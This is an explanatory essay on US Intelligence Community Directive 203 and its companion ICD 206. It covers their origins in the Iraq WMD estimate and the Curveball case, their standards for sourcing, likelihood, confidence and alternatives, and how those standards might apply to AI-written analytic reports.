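# Intelligence Community Directive 203 as a model for transparency in AI-assisted analytic products

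## What is ICD 203, and why was it written?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) governs how US intelligence agencies reason and write when they assess a question for the government. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is six pages long. It covers what a report should disclose about its sources, how analysts should express uncertainty, and how they should distinguish what they have learned from what they suppose. It does not mention artificial intelligence.

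People who want AI systems to report openly have still taken an interest in ICD 203. A president who reads an intelligence assessment usually cannot question the informant or inspect the satellite. Someone who reads an AI-written report similarly sees a fluently written conclusion but not the work behind it. ICD 203 is a short, public attempt to deal with that problem, and US agencies have used it extensively for almost twenty years.

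Some borrowing from the directive has begun. In December 2024 the office that issues it set rules for citing public and commercial data, and Federal News Network reported that these cover services powered by AI. More informally, one personal website keeps logs of research runs. An entry there, *DNI.gov — ICD 203 Analytic Standards* (2026), belongs to a project on standards for AI-assisted writing and takes its probability scale from the directive. Another, *ICD 203 Defines Nine Tradecraft Standards* (2026), rates a claim about the directive "almost certain" and discloses that the run could not parse the directive's PDF and relied on secondary sources. One person's web pages are not evidence that the method works, but its appeal is easy to see, because the second entry shows readers where its conclusion is weak.

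### The agencies and their directives

The intelligence community (IC) is the group of US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, such as the CIA and the NSA. There are 18 of them, according to an August 2025 fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the community. The director (DNI) instructs the agencies mainly through numbered directives, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Directives in the 200 series deal with analysis, including ICD 203 and its companion on sourcing, ICD 206. A separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, dates from January 2025.

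ICD 203 applies to analytic products, which are reports, briefings, graphics or databases in which analysts give readers their assessment of a question. A paper that uses an intercepted phone call to argue that a government is preparing for war is an analytic product, but the intercepted call itself is not. The readers, called "customers" in the directive, include the president, cabinet officials, military commanders and members of Congress.

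### From the Iraq estimate to the directive

Two failures led to the directive. The first was that the intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment of the whole intelligence community that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The search for them after the 2003 invasion found none.

The estimate was badly written as well as wrong. A National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom-of-information request, describes it as one of several estimates from the early 2000s that used the language of confidence without defining it. Readers could see that analysts were confident in a judgment but could not tell what that confidence was based on.

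Congress responded by reorganising the intelligence community. That September, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2004) unanimously approved its reform bill, which was meant to turn a Cold War structure into an integrated one. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) followed in December. It created ODNI and included three sections on the quality of analysis: section 1017 on alternative analysis, section 1019 on analytic integrity and section 1020 on safeguarding objectivity.

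ICD 203 comes from Section 1019, which required the DNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft (the profession's term for its working methods). The section also specified what reviewers should look for. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, a review should cover whether a product properly describes the quality and reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty or confidence, separates intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. ODNI turned these criteria for reviewers into requirements for analysts, adopting them almost word for word as the directive's first four tradecraft standards.

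DNI Mike McConnell issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007. FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* quoted its instruction that assessments must not be "distorted or altered" to support a policy, a political viewpoint or an audience. *Benchmarking Best Practices*, Bishop's (2024) short history for the National Intelligence University, recounts how the Act's four items became eight standards in the directive. The 2015 revision increased the number to nine.

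The 2007 text did not fix one of the old problems. It required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels, and agencies settled on different criteria. In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, deputy director Robert Cardillo issued guidance that separated the probability of an event from the analysts' confidence in their judgment. The present version, which DNI James Clapper signed on 2 January 2015, includes that separation. According to ODNI's released paper, the change did not end the confusion.

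ODNI has since made two technical amendments. One strengthened the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. It made the post independent, with a direct line to a deputy director, and put its holder at the head of a network of similar officials in the agencies. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) dates this amendment to 21 December 2022, as does the name of the file Bishop links to. Searchable text of the directive gives 21 January 2022, which cannot be right because the amendment cites a memorandum from August 2022.

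The other amendment made training annual. The directive had previously required agency heads only to ensure that their training programs covered the standards. On 23 December 2022, two days after the ombuds amendment, Congress enacted a yearly training requirement, and ODNI approved the revised directive in June 2023.

### What the directive requires

At the top level ICD 203 has five Analytic Standards. Analysis must be:

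- objective, which includes analysts' awareness of their own assumptions and a duty to consider contrary information;
- independent of political consideration;
- timely enough for the customer to act on it;
- based on all available sources of intelligence information;
- consistent with the Analytic Tradecraft Standards.

The last of these contains nine further standards, which are what most people mean when they cite ICD 203. The directive numbers them but doesn't name them. Analysts use one-word nicknames for them, which Bishop records.

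| | Nickname | What an analytic product should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind it |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Express how likely an event is and how well founded the judgment is, and explain the doubt that remains |
| 3 | Distinguishing | Keep intelligence information apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgments |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
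| 5 | Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications of the analysis |
| 6 | Logic | Put the main message up front and support it with coherent reasoning |
| 7 | Consistency | Explain how its judgments match or differ from those published before |
| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, in terms clear enough to check |
| 9 | Visual | Use tables, charts or images where they convey a point better than prose |

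The first four standards are about disclosure, and they matter most for applying the directive to AI. The others guard against reports that are fully open but useless. Under the accuracy standard, for example, analysts should not avoid a hard judgment to lower their risk of being wrong. An author who hedged every sentence could satisfy a crude reading of the uncertainty standard but would still fail the accuracy standard.

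ICD 203 is worded less strictly than the word "directive" suggests. All products "shall be consistent" with its standards, but almost every sentence in the nine tradecraft standards uses "should". "Must" appears as an instruction to the writer only in the standard on uncertainty, where it applies to the fixed list of probability terms, a disclaimer for products that mix terms from two lists, and a ban on putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

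Agencies are to apply the standards to each product "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", and to the type and scope of its source information, its production timeline and its customers. A note written overnight in a crisis can therefore be less thorough than an estimate that took months. The consistency standard gives the example of a daily crisis report, which should flag any change of judgment but need not confirm on other days that nothing has changed. Agencies may also add standards to suit their missions. This flexibility is probably a large part of why one document can serve 18 organisations, but it also means that two reviewers can disagree about what was appropriate and both be reading the rule correctly.

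### Who enforces it

Enforcement works mainly through review after publication. ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration runs a community-wide review program and picks subjects or regions for specific attention each year. Reviewers grade a sample of each agency's products on a four-point scale for every standard. *Objectivity*, a page on ODNI's archived website, says that ODNI reviews hundreds of products from all the agencies and also interviews senior customers. The findings go to the agencies and to Congress. The law, as worded in the U.S. Code (2012), required the DNI to send the two congressional intelligence committees a report on the reviews every year.

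Agency heads must also ensure that their agencies' products apply the standards, run their own reviews, report on those reviews to the deputy director every year, train their analysts annually, and name someone to handle analysts' concerns.

An analyst who thinks a superior has distorted a judgment starts with the person or office that handles such complaints at their agency. If the agency's procedures don't resolve the complaint, or the analyst doubts that they will stay confidential, the analyst can go to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, who may counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry. The ombuds can have no other job in ODNI. The current U.S. Code also requires ODNI to survey the intelligence community's staff on analytic objectivity every year.

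ICD 203 contains no penalties for noncompliance. The closest thing to one came in the 2022 training law, which required heads of analysis to report to Congress on how compliance with the directive counted in performance reviews, bonuses and promotions.

It is hard to establish how well the directive works. When the Defense Department's inspector general examined four military commands in 2023, all four had programs to apply it, and the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres were holding their review boards. US Cyber Command, which is outside the IC and had set up a board voluntarily, had not convened it since March 2020. New analysts at all four commands had gone without training in the standards during the pandemic. The inspector general concluded that some analysts might not know the standards. This is a modest finding, but it matters because the system depends on analysts knowing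 the rules before they write.

Bishop writes that the standards have steadily improved analysis. However, ODNI and the agencies' own evaluators judge that improvement, and the article Bishop cites for it dates from 2011, before the current version of the directive. Critics such as Mark Lowenthal and Josh Kerbel see the standards as elementary and the grading as a relic of production-line thinking. Bishop thinks the standards improve the weakest analysis without necessarily improving the best, which seems about right for a checklist. A later section examines whether two graders would give the same report the same mark.

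### The directive in 2026

ODNI does not appear to have replaced ICD 203 in 2026. In April, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive, under a notice that all IC policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". In July, the archived copy had the same notice and entry, and the Federation of American Scientists' list showed nothing newer than the 2015 text. Both lists could miss small changes, since neither records the 2022 and 2023 amendments. Congress amended both section 1019 and the training requirement in December 2025.

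The office behind the directive has changed far more than the text. In the August 2025 fact sheet, ODNI announced plans to shrink by nearly half and to fold the National Intelligence University, which published Bishop's history, into another institution. The unit that grades products was not on the list of closures, but it needs staff to grade hundreds of products a year. Further cuts followed, and in July 2026 MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reported the fourth round under the acting director, Bill Pulte. By November the new DNI, Jay Clayton, was struggling to find analysts because the CIA was reluctant to lend its staff, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026).

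The standard of political independence is under particular strain. The fact sheet justified closing ODNI's long-range forecasting group partly by claiming that its draft report had violated tradecraft standards to push a political agenda. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), meanwhile, quotes Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* on an unpublished survey by the CIA's ombudsman, in which the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly. The survey was voluntary and Harris could not establish how many people answered, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the concern is. Still, both episodes illustrate a limit of any such standard: the people in charge of applying it can also invoke it against work they dislike.

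### The AI terms

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is the user's question or instruction, plus anything the surrounding software adds.

In the basic form of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make the correct fragment more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, called the training data. The finished model can reproduce many facts, but its parameters contain no index linking each fact to the documents it came from.

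Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers written by experts or people's ratings of the model's replies. Developers use it to give a model a specialty or a style, and it can change which claims appear in the model's answers and how confident they sound.

In retrieval, software searches for documents and copies passages from them into a language model's prompt, so that the model can answer from them and cite them. The model's parameters still affect which passages it relies on and how it fills the gaps between them.

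Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Training data, fine-tuning data and retrieved documents may each have such a record.

Suppose an analyst asks a model with retrieval whether a navy could sail from a certain port in January. The model's answer cites a harbour survey from the search results for the depth of the channel and adds that the port usually freezes in winter. The survey is a source in the ordinary sense of ICD 203, a document that a reader can identify, fetch and judge. If the remark about ice came from the model's parameters, there is no document to cite for it, but the two statements look the same on the page.

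## What must an intelligence report say about its sources?

ICD 203's first tradecraft standard requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, so a list of references is not enough. An analyst who cites a harbour survey for the depth of a channel should also tell the reader if the survey is thirty years old, or if the port's owners paid for it. A separate directive, ICD 206, sets the form this information takes and where it goes on the page.

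The case of the informant codenamed Curveball, who was behind much of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, makes both directives easier to understand.

### The Curveball case

Most of what the public knows about Curveball comes from the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission). Its 2005 report sets out its remedies for bad analysis in a chapter called *Analysis*.

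Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, which would have been very hard for inspectors to find. That service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that collected intelligence from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports of his statements.

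At first, American analysts described this evidence fairly well. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that the agencies could not confirm it. The October 2002 estimate omitted both warnings. In it, analysts judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources, and described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed credible.

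The commission found that the "multiple sources" were Curveball and three other people who had supplied one report each, and that Defense HUMINT had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator. "Credible" meant only that analysts considered Curveball's account technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that Curveball himself was trustworthy.

Curveball had made the story up. After the invasion, investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. He had also been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally got to question him in March 2004, and the agency recalled his reporting that May.

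Nobody could have included those discoveries in the estimate, but US intelligence officers already knew a good deal in October 2002 that would have made a reader cautious.

### What makes a source credible?

ICD 203 names the factors that can affect a source's quality and credibility, and ICD 206 repeats them in its glossary. Analysts choose the factors that bear on their judgment and don't have to cover the rest. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a guide for working analysts, turns each factor into a question that a reader might ask.

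**Accuracy and completeness** concern whether the source has been right before and how much of the subject it covers. Curveball's reports were detailed, but a second foreign service that also received them told the CIA in April 2002 that it had found inconsistencies.

**Denial and deception.** Denial means hiding things from intelligence collectors, and deception means feeding them misleading information. Considering this factor should make analysts more careful about their evidence, but in Curveball's case it had the opposite effect. Satellite images showed a wall across the path supposedly used by the mobile plants he described. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to mislead satellite surveillance, and they continued to believe him.

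A report must say when its information was true as well as when it was published, because some facts, such as a government's intentions, can change overnight. The estimate stated its conclusion in the present tense, although Curveball's reports were at least a year old by then and described events going back to the mid-1990s.

**Technical elements of collection** are the details of how the information was obtained, such as the resolution of a photograph or the gaps in a recording. In Curveball's case, one such detail was that foreign officers questioned him and the Americans read an account of his answers.

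A report must describe the source's access, meaning whether the source saw the events, heard about them from someone else, or guessed. Curveball claimed to have worked on the program himself. In December 2002 a senior CIA operations officer argued that the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to one of the sites, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

Neither directive defines **validation**, and people use the word in two ways. Pangea Research takes it to mean that independent sources have corroborated the information. The commission used it to mean vetting, in which collectors confirm a source's identity, test its reliability and motives, and check that no hostile service controls it. CIA analysts had compared Curveball's story with earlier reporting and found it plausible, but nobody on the American side had vetted him. Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a conduit and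 thought validation was the analysts' job.

A source may have a motive to lie, or may be honest but biased. The CIA later suspected that Curveball had invented his story to gain permanent asylum. An operations officer had noted in December 2002 that Curveball was more forthcoming when he still needed help with resettlement.

**Expertise** is the source's ability to understand and correctly report what he or she saw. Curveball was a trained engineer, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. His expertise probably helped make him so convincing. A fabricator can do well on one factor and badly on the rest, so a single word like "credible" is a poor description of a source.

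The standard also covers "data, and methodologies", but the directives give much less guidance on these. Under ICD 203, products should identify the methods behind their judgments. ICD 206 has a detailed format for citing a document but none for describing a method. This gap matters more when the method involves a language model.

### How ICD 206 works

The commission wanted finished intelligence to cite its sources, as work in law and science does. In *Analysis*, it pointed out that analysts generally had to give their sources to internal reviewers anyway. It expected some analysts to object that customers would go back to the originals and redo the analysis. The commission did not think this was inherently bad, since customers should be able to question a judgment and analysts should be able to defend it.

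ODNI issued the first ICD 206 in October 2007 and the current version, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, on 22 January 2015, less than three weeks after the current ICD 203. Its main aims are to let readers judge the quality and scope of the sources and find those sources for themselves.

The directive defines a source broadly, as an originator or a "discrete parcel" of information that contributes to the basis for analysis, affects it or helps to evaluate it. A source can be a person, a book, a database, a tweet or a single quotation. Under this definition, Curveball was a source, and so was each report about what he said.

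Information about sources appears in four forms.

| Form | Status | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | Required | A numbered endnote that identifies a source and helps the reader retrieve it |
| Source descriptor | Required, in the text or the endnote | A short account of what makes that source more or less credible |
| Source summary statement | "Strongly encouraged" | An assessment of all the sources taken together |
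| Appended reference citation | Optional | Background or further reading that did not affect the conclusions |

#### Source reference citations

An analyst must add a source reference citation whenever the text refers directly to a source, for example with "according to", or whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, even if the text never mentions it. The directive's examples include judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. Under this rule, the "high confidence" in the Iraq estimate would have needed endnotes to whatever reports supported it.

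Each endnote has up to nine elements. Five identify the source:

- its originator, author or owner;
- an unambiguous identifier, such as a report number;
- its title;
- its date of publication or, for an undated web page, the date of access;
- the page number, where there is one.

Three more items are security markings for the endnote itself, the information the analyst took from the source, and the source as a whole. The last item is the source descriptor, which the analyst can leave out of the endnote if it is already in the text.

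The citation should lead to the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. An analyst who learns of a government report from a newspaper should cite the report itself if it is available and usable. The most original record of what Curveball said would have been the transcripts of his interviews. The CIA was still trying to get them in late January 2003, about a week before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations.

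A reader who opens a cited source should also be able to see why it was cited. If its relevance isn't obvious, perhaps because it matters only when read with another source, the analyst has to explain the connection in the text.

#### Appended reference citations

Some material informs a report without supporting any particular conclusion. For example, a general history of a port might inform a paper on whether a navy can leave that port in January. The analyst can list such material after the endnotes as an appended reference citation, with a short explanation of why it is included.

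ODNI forbids analysts from adding these references solely to show how much research they did, and tells them to avoid "exhaustive source listings" in general. Pangea Research explains that forty footnotes are no more useful to readers than none if readers can't tell which sources the analysis mainly relied on.

#### Descriptors and summary statements

A source's descriptor should preferably appear in the main text. If the text names the source, it should also include the descriptor, so that readers see the claim and the warning together.

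For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. They can write their own descriptors for most public information, because web pages rarely include a reliability assessment.

A source summary statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI considers this statement more important when a report is complex or cites many sources.

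#### Sources that change or disappear

A citation to a deleted web page is useless to the reader, so when analysts cite something that may change or vanish, such as an internet posting, a phone call or a chat session, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If a report's judgments are meant to hold for a set period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

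A year is short compared with the 19 months the CIA took after the Iraq estimate to recall Curveball's reporting. His reports were in official systems and would have survived, but an analyst's only record of a phone call might not have.

Under the directive, agencies must also report to ODNI any sources that the nine elements do not suit, and ODNI can then write supplementary guidance. The December 2024 standard is an example and, according to Federal News Network, covers AI-powered services.

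### What the Iraq estimate could have disclosed

With what US intelligence officers knew in October 2002, a descriptor for Curveball could have read something like this:

> The source is an Iraqi chemical engineer and asylum seeker who claims to have worked on the mobile plants. A foreign service questions him and will not let US officers question him. No US agency has vetted him. His technical detail is plausible, but a second foreign service has found inconsistencies in his account and doubts he is wholly reliable. Satellite images contradict his description of one site. His reports date from 2000 and 2001.

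The source summary statement would have mattered even more:

> The judgment that Iraq has mobile biological weapons plants rests almost entirely on one defector, who was the source of about 100 reports. Two other human sources support it with one report each. We have disregarded a third, who was the subject of a fabrication notice in May 2002. Iraqi military documents mention mobile fermentation, and imagery confirms that some of the facilities the defector described exist, but neither shows that Iraq built the plants. UN inspectors searched for years without finding any.

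The commission accepted that policymakers might still have believed Curveball after reading this, but they would at least have known the risk.

If ICD 206 had been in force, it would probably have exposed how much depended on one man, though endnotes alone might not have been enough. Almost 100 reports can fill many endnotes, and a reader who skims them could easily mistake one informant's reports for a mass of evidence. A summary statement is best suited to correcting that impression, but ODNI only encourages it and does not require it.

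The directive is less likely to have revealed the doubts about Curveball. Many of them were in the CIA's internal messages about handling him, which the agency did not share with analysts elsewhere. An analyst at another agency who took the descriptor from the source document, as ICD 206 requires, could have repeated a description that omitted those doubts. The CIA's own weapons analysts had seen the doubts and trusted Curveball anyway, so they could have honestly written a much more favorable descriptor than the one above.

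A general weakness of disclosure rules is that they can't make anyone vet a source, even when they make analysts show readers what they know and believe about it.

### Limits and exceptions

ICD 206 covers only the types of product that agencies nominate, in consultation with ODNI, for a central list. An agency can ask to exempt a type of product from particular provisions if "mission critical circumstances" will consistently prevent it from complying. The agency must explain the circumstances in writing, and a deputy director at ODNI decides.

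In a crisis, an agency can send out a report before its sourcing is complete, but it must reissue the report with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. This exception is sensible because a warning must arrive before an attack to be useful. However, the customer may act on the first version before the second arrives, and bad sources often do the most damage when decisions are most urgent.

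Analysts can also omit elements from an endnote if including them would make the endnote more highly classified than the report, provided that someone with the right access can still find the source. In 2015 the intelligence community did not yet have a common system for giving each reader customised access to the cited material, and ODNI instructed the agencies to adopt one "as soon as practicable".

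A correct citation can also become misleading after publication if its source is discredited. One source for the Iraq estimate was a fabricator with links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice about him in May 2002 but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. Within months they were using his information again, and it went into both the estimate and Powell's speech.

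In *Analysis* the commission proposed an electronic system that would flag a discredited report and every product that cited it, much as legal databases have long done for court decisions. ICD 206 helps by making agencies keep fully sourced copies of their products, but it does not require such flags. ODNI's memorandum *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* deals with stopping further use of products that turn out to contain false or misleading information.

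The largest exception is for analytic products prepared for public release, from which ODNI requires agencies to remove the sourcing information. A good descriptor of a human source could get that person killed. ICD 206 therefore provides transparency only inside the government. Readers outside it see the judgments without the endnotes or descriptors, and have to rely on how the analysts worded their conclusions.

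## How must a report state uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives?

ICD 203's second, third and fourth tradecraft standards govern how a report states uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. Readers need these standards even when they can see every endnote, because a list of sources doesn't show how confident the analyst is in the conclusion.

### Likelihood

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks an event or development is. Analysts must express it using terms from a fixed scale of seven bands, and the directive gives two equivalent terms for each band.

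| Probability | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one row of the directive's table of probability terms. A reader who sees "likely" in one sentence and "probable" in the next may look for a difference that isn't there.

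Words such as "might", "could" and "possible" are not on ICD 203's likelihood scale. A statement that the fictional country Norland "might invade" is fair whether the chance is 2% or 90%, so events can never prove it wrong.

The bands are narrow at the ends and wide in between. "Likely" covers everything from slightly better than even to 80%. Neighbouring bands also share a boundary, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". No term covers a chance below 1%, so an analyst who puts the risk of a nuclear accident at one in a thousand has to use the same term as for a risk of one in 25. This is awkward because rare disasters are among the cases where the fourth standard requires the most care.

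### Confidence

Confidence is the analyst's view of how well founded a judgment is. It may depend on the reasoning, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic.

Two judgments can have the same likelihood but deserve different amounts of trust. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. An analyst asked about a coup in a country she has barely studied may also answer "roughly even chance", but mostly out of ignorance. One good report could change her answer completely, so a policymaker might sensibly wait for it.

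Analysts must not put a confidence label, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that Norland will probably invade" may think "high confidence" strengthens "probably" and conclude that an invasion is nearly certain. The directive does not require these labels, and analysts can instead describe the grounds for their confidence in ordinary words.

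Analysts should also explain why they are uncertain. The causes may include the type, age or amount of information, gaps in their knowledge, or the nature of the issue. For example, analysts may be unsure whether a country will invade because they have no images of its base since October, or because its president has not decided. New satellite images would help only with the first problem. Analysts should then explain how the uncertainty affects the analysis, including how far a judgment depends on assumptions.

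### Assumptions and judgments

The third standard distinguishes intelligence information from analysts' assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition "used to frame or support an argument". A judgment is a conclusion drawn from intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. For example, satellite images showing six ships taking on fuel are information. Analysts may assume that the ships have full crews and judge that they will sail within a week.

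Arguments rest on too many assumptions for a readable report to list them all. ODNI asks analysts to state an assumption when the argument would fail without it or when it bridges a key gap in the information. Analysts should then explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong.

In the Curveball case, analysts assumed that the wall in the satellite images was temporary. They should have warned that if the wall was permanent, the mobile plants could not have used the path as Curveball described.

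British rules on assumptions are looser. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets common standards for intelligence assessments, under which analysts "may" state a linchpin assumption and should "understand" what follows if it is incorrect. ICD 203's wording is better for transparency because a reader can't check what an analyst understands but doesn't write down.

### Alternatives and indicators

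ODNI calls the fourth standard "analysis of alternatives", meaning the systematic evaluation of different hypotheses about why something happened, what will happen soon, or what might happen in the more distant future. Analysts should identify and assess plausible hypotheses, especially when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an improbable event would have large effects.

"Other explanations are possible" does not meet this standard because it names no specific alternative. An analyst who raises an alternative should discuss matters such as its assumptions, its likelihood and its implications for US interests.

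Indicators, which all three standards mention, are developments that would change the assessment if detected. Analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would make a major judgment more or less certain and indicators that would alter it. They should also identify indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely, and the directive does not qualify this instruction with "as appropriate".

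### Rewriting a faulty paragraph

Suppose it is early December and analysts are watching Norland's fleet at the port of Varn. Satellite images show six landing ships taking on fuel and vehicles. A defence ministry clerk whose past reports were accurate says a colleague told him the president had approved a landing on Skerry Island. Norland holds a landing exercise every February. Varn is frozen, and the only icebreaker has been in dry dock since October.

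An analyst writes:

> We have high confidence that Norland will probably seize Skerry Island this winter. Its navy is preparing an invasion at Varn, and the president has approved the plan. Ice will not be a problem. Other explanations are possible, and the situation could change quickly.

The repair takes six steps.

1. **Separate information from judgment.** The images show ships loading, and "preparing an invasion" is the analyst's interpretation. The president's approval is a second-hand report that the paragraph presents as fact.
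2. **Say what is likely, and by when.** "Seize" combines an attempt with its success, but the evidence concerns only the attempt. "This winter" needs a date. The analyst thinks the chance of an attempt by 31 January is about 60%, so the right term is "likely".
3. **Give confidence its own sentence, with reasons.** One second-hand source on the president's intentions can't support high confidence.
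4. **State the assumption about ice.** The fleet can't leave unless the icebreaker is ready. ODNI does not specify whether "likely" should already allow for the chance that an assumption is false, and this can change the answer. If the chance of a landing is 75% with a working icebreaker, and the chance of a working icebreaker is 80%, the overall chance is 60%. If the icebreaker has only an even chance of being ready, the overall figure falls to about 38%, which is "unlikely". The analyst should therefore tell the reader which figure the term describes.
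5. **Name and assess an alternative.** The obvious one is that the ships are loading early for the exercise.
6. **Choose indicators that separate the hypotheses.** Ships take on fuel before an invasion and before an exercise, so more fuel barges would reveal little. Suppose, however, that Norland would set up field hospitals before eight in ten invasions but only one in ten exercises. If those were the only two explanations, seeing the hospitals would multiply the odds of an invasion by eight. Odds of 3 to 2 (60%) would become 12 to 1 (about 92%), and "likely" would become "very likely".

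The result might read:

> Norland is likely to attempt a landing on Skerry Island by 31 January. We have low confidence in this judgment because our only source on the president's intentions heard of them second-hand, and because ships load in the same way before an exercise. Satellite images from 3 December show six landing ships at Varn taking on fuel and vehicles. A defence ministry clerk who has reported accurately before says a colleague told him that the president had approved a landing. We assume that Norland's only icebreaker, in dry dock since October, will be ready in January, although our estimate allows for some risk of delay. We have no information about the repairs. Without the icebreaker the fleet cannot leave Varn, and there is almost no chance of a landing by 31 January. The main alternative is that the ships are loading early for February's exercise. This is unlikely, because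 they have started six weeks sooner than in any of the past four years. An exercise would still bring the fleet within a day's sail of the island, where US ships patrol. Field hospitals at Varn would make a landing more likely. Invitations to foreign observers, which Norland sends before every exercise, would make it less likely.

A real product would also have endnotes. The new version is several times longer than the old one, which is a drawback, but a customer who reads only the first two sentences still learns the likelihood, the date and the main weakness.

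### Do readers understand the terms?

The scale only works if "likely" means roughly the same to the reader as to the analyst. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant.

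The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw only the probability terms. Another could click a link to the directive's table, and a third could see the percentages by moving the mouse over a term. The last group saw the percentages in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official band, as a share of the whole span the two covered. For example, the official band for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a participant took the term to mean 1–15%, the two ranges shared 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%.

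Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalised people for being precise. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% falls wholly within the official band but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data and measured how much of each reader's range fell inside the band, which gives that reader 100%.

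| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate within the band, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Percentages on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Scores rise under the more lenient measure, but the brackets clearly do best under both. A table elsewhere helps little, partly because people seldom look at it. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it at all, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements.

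These participants were not senior government or military officials, and people who regularly read intelligence reports may know the scale better. But experience may not solve the problem, because Wintle and colleagues cite research in which trained weather forecasters attached different numbers to the same term in different contexts.

People had the most trouble interpreting "unlikely", and their answers varied more for both negative terms than for the positive ones. When 809 people interpreted the terms without any surrounding statement, they agreed closely with the directive on "roughly even chance", but they gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the directive does and "almost certainly" a lower one. Analysts' strongest warnings may therefore sound weaker than intended.

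Analysts have similar difficulties. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to interpret English probability terms, mostly from the British scale. Their answers did not fully match the official scales. The participants also interpreted lines of varying darkness or thickness, used in place of words, but they disagreed about as much over the lines as over the terms.

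One remedy is to base the probability bands on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) and found that people understood them better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. The case for replacing ICD 203's bands is weaker than this suggests, though, because in Wintle and colleagues' larger sample, the public's interpretations of the words matched those bands reasonably well.

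### Words or numbers?

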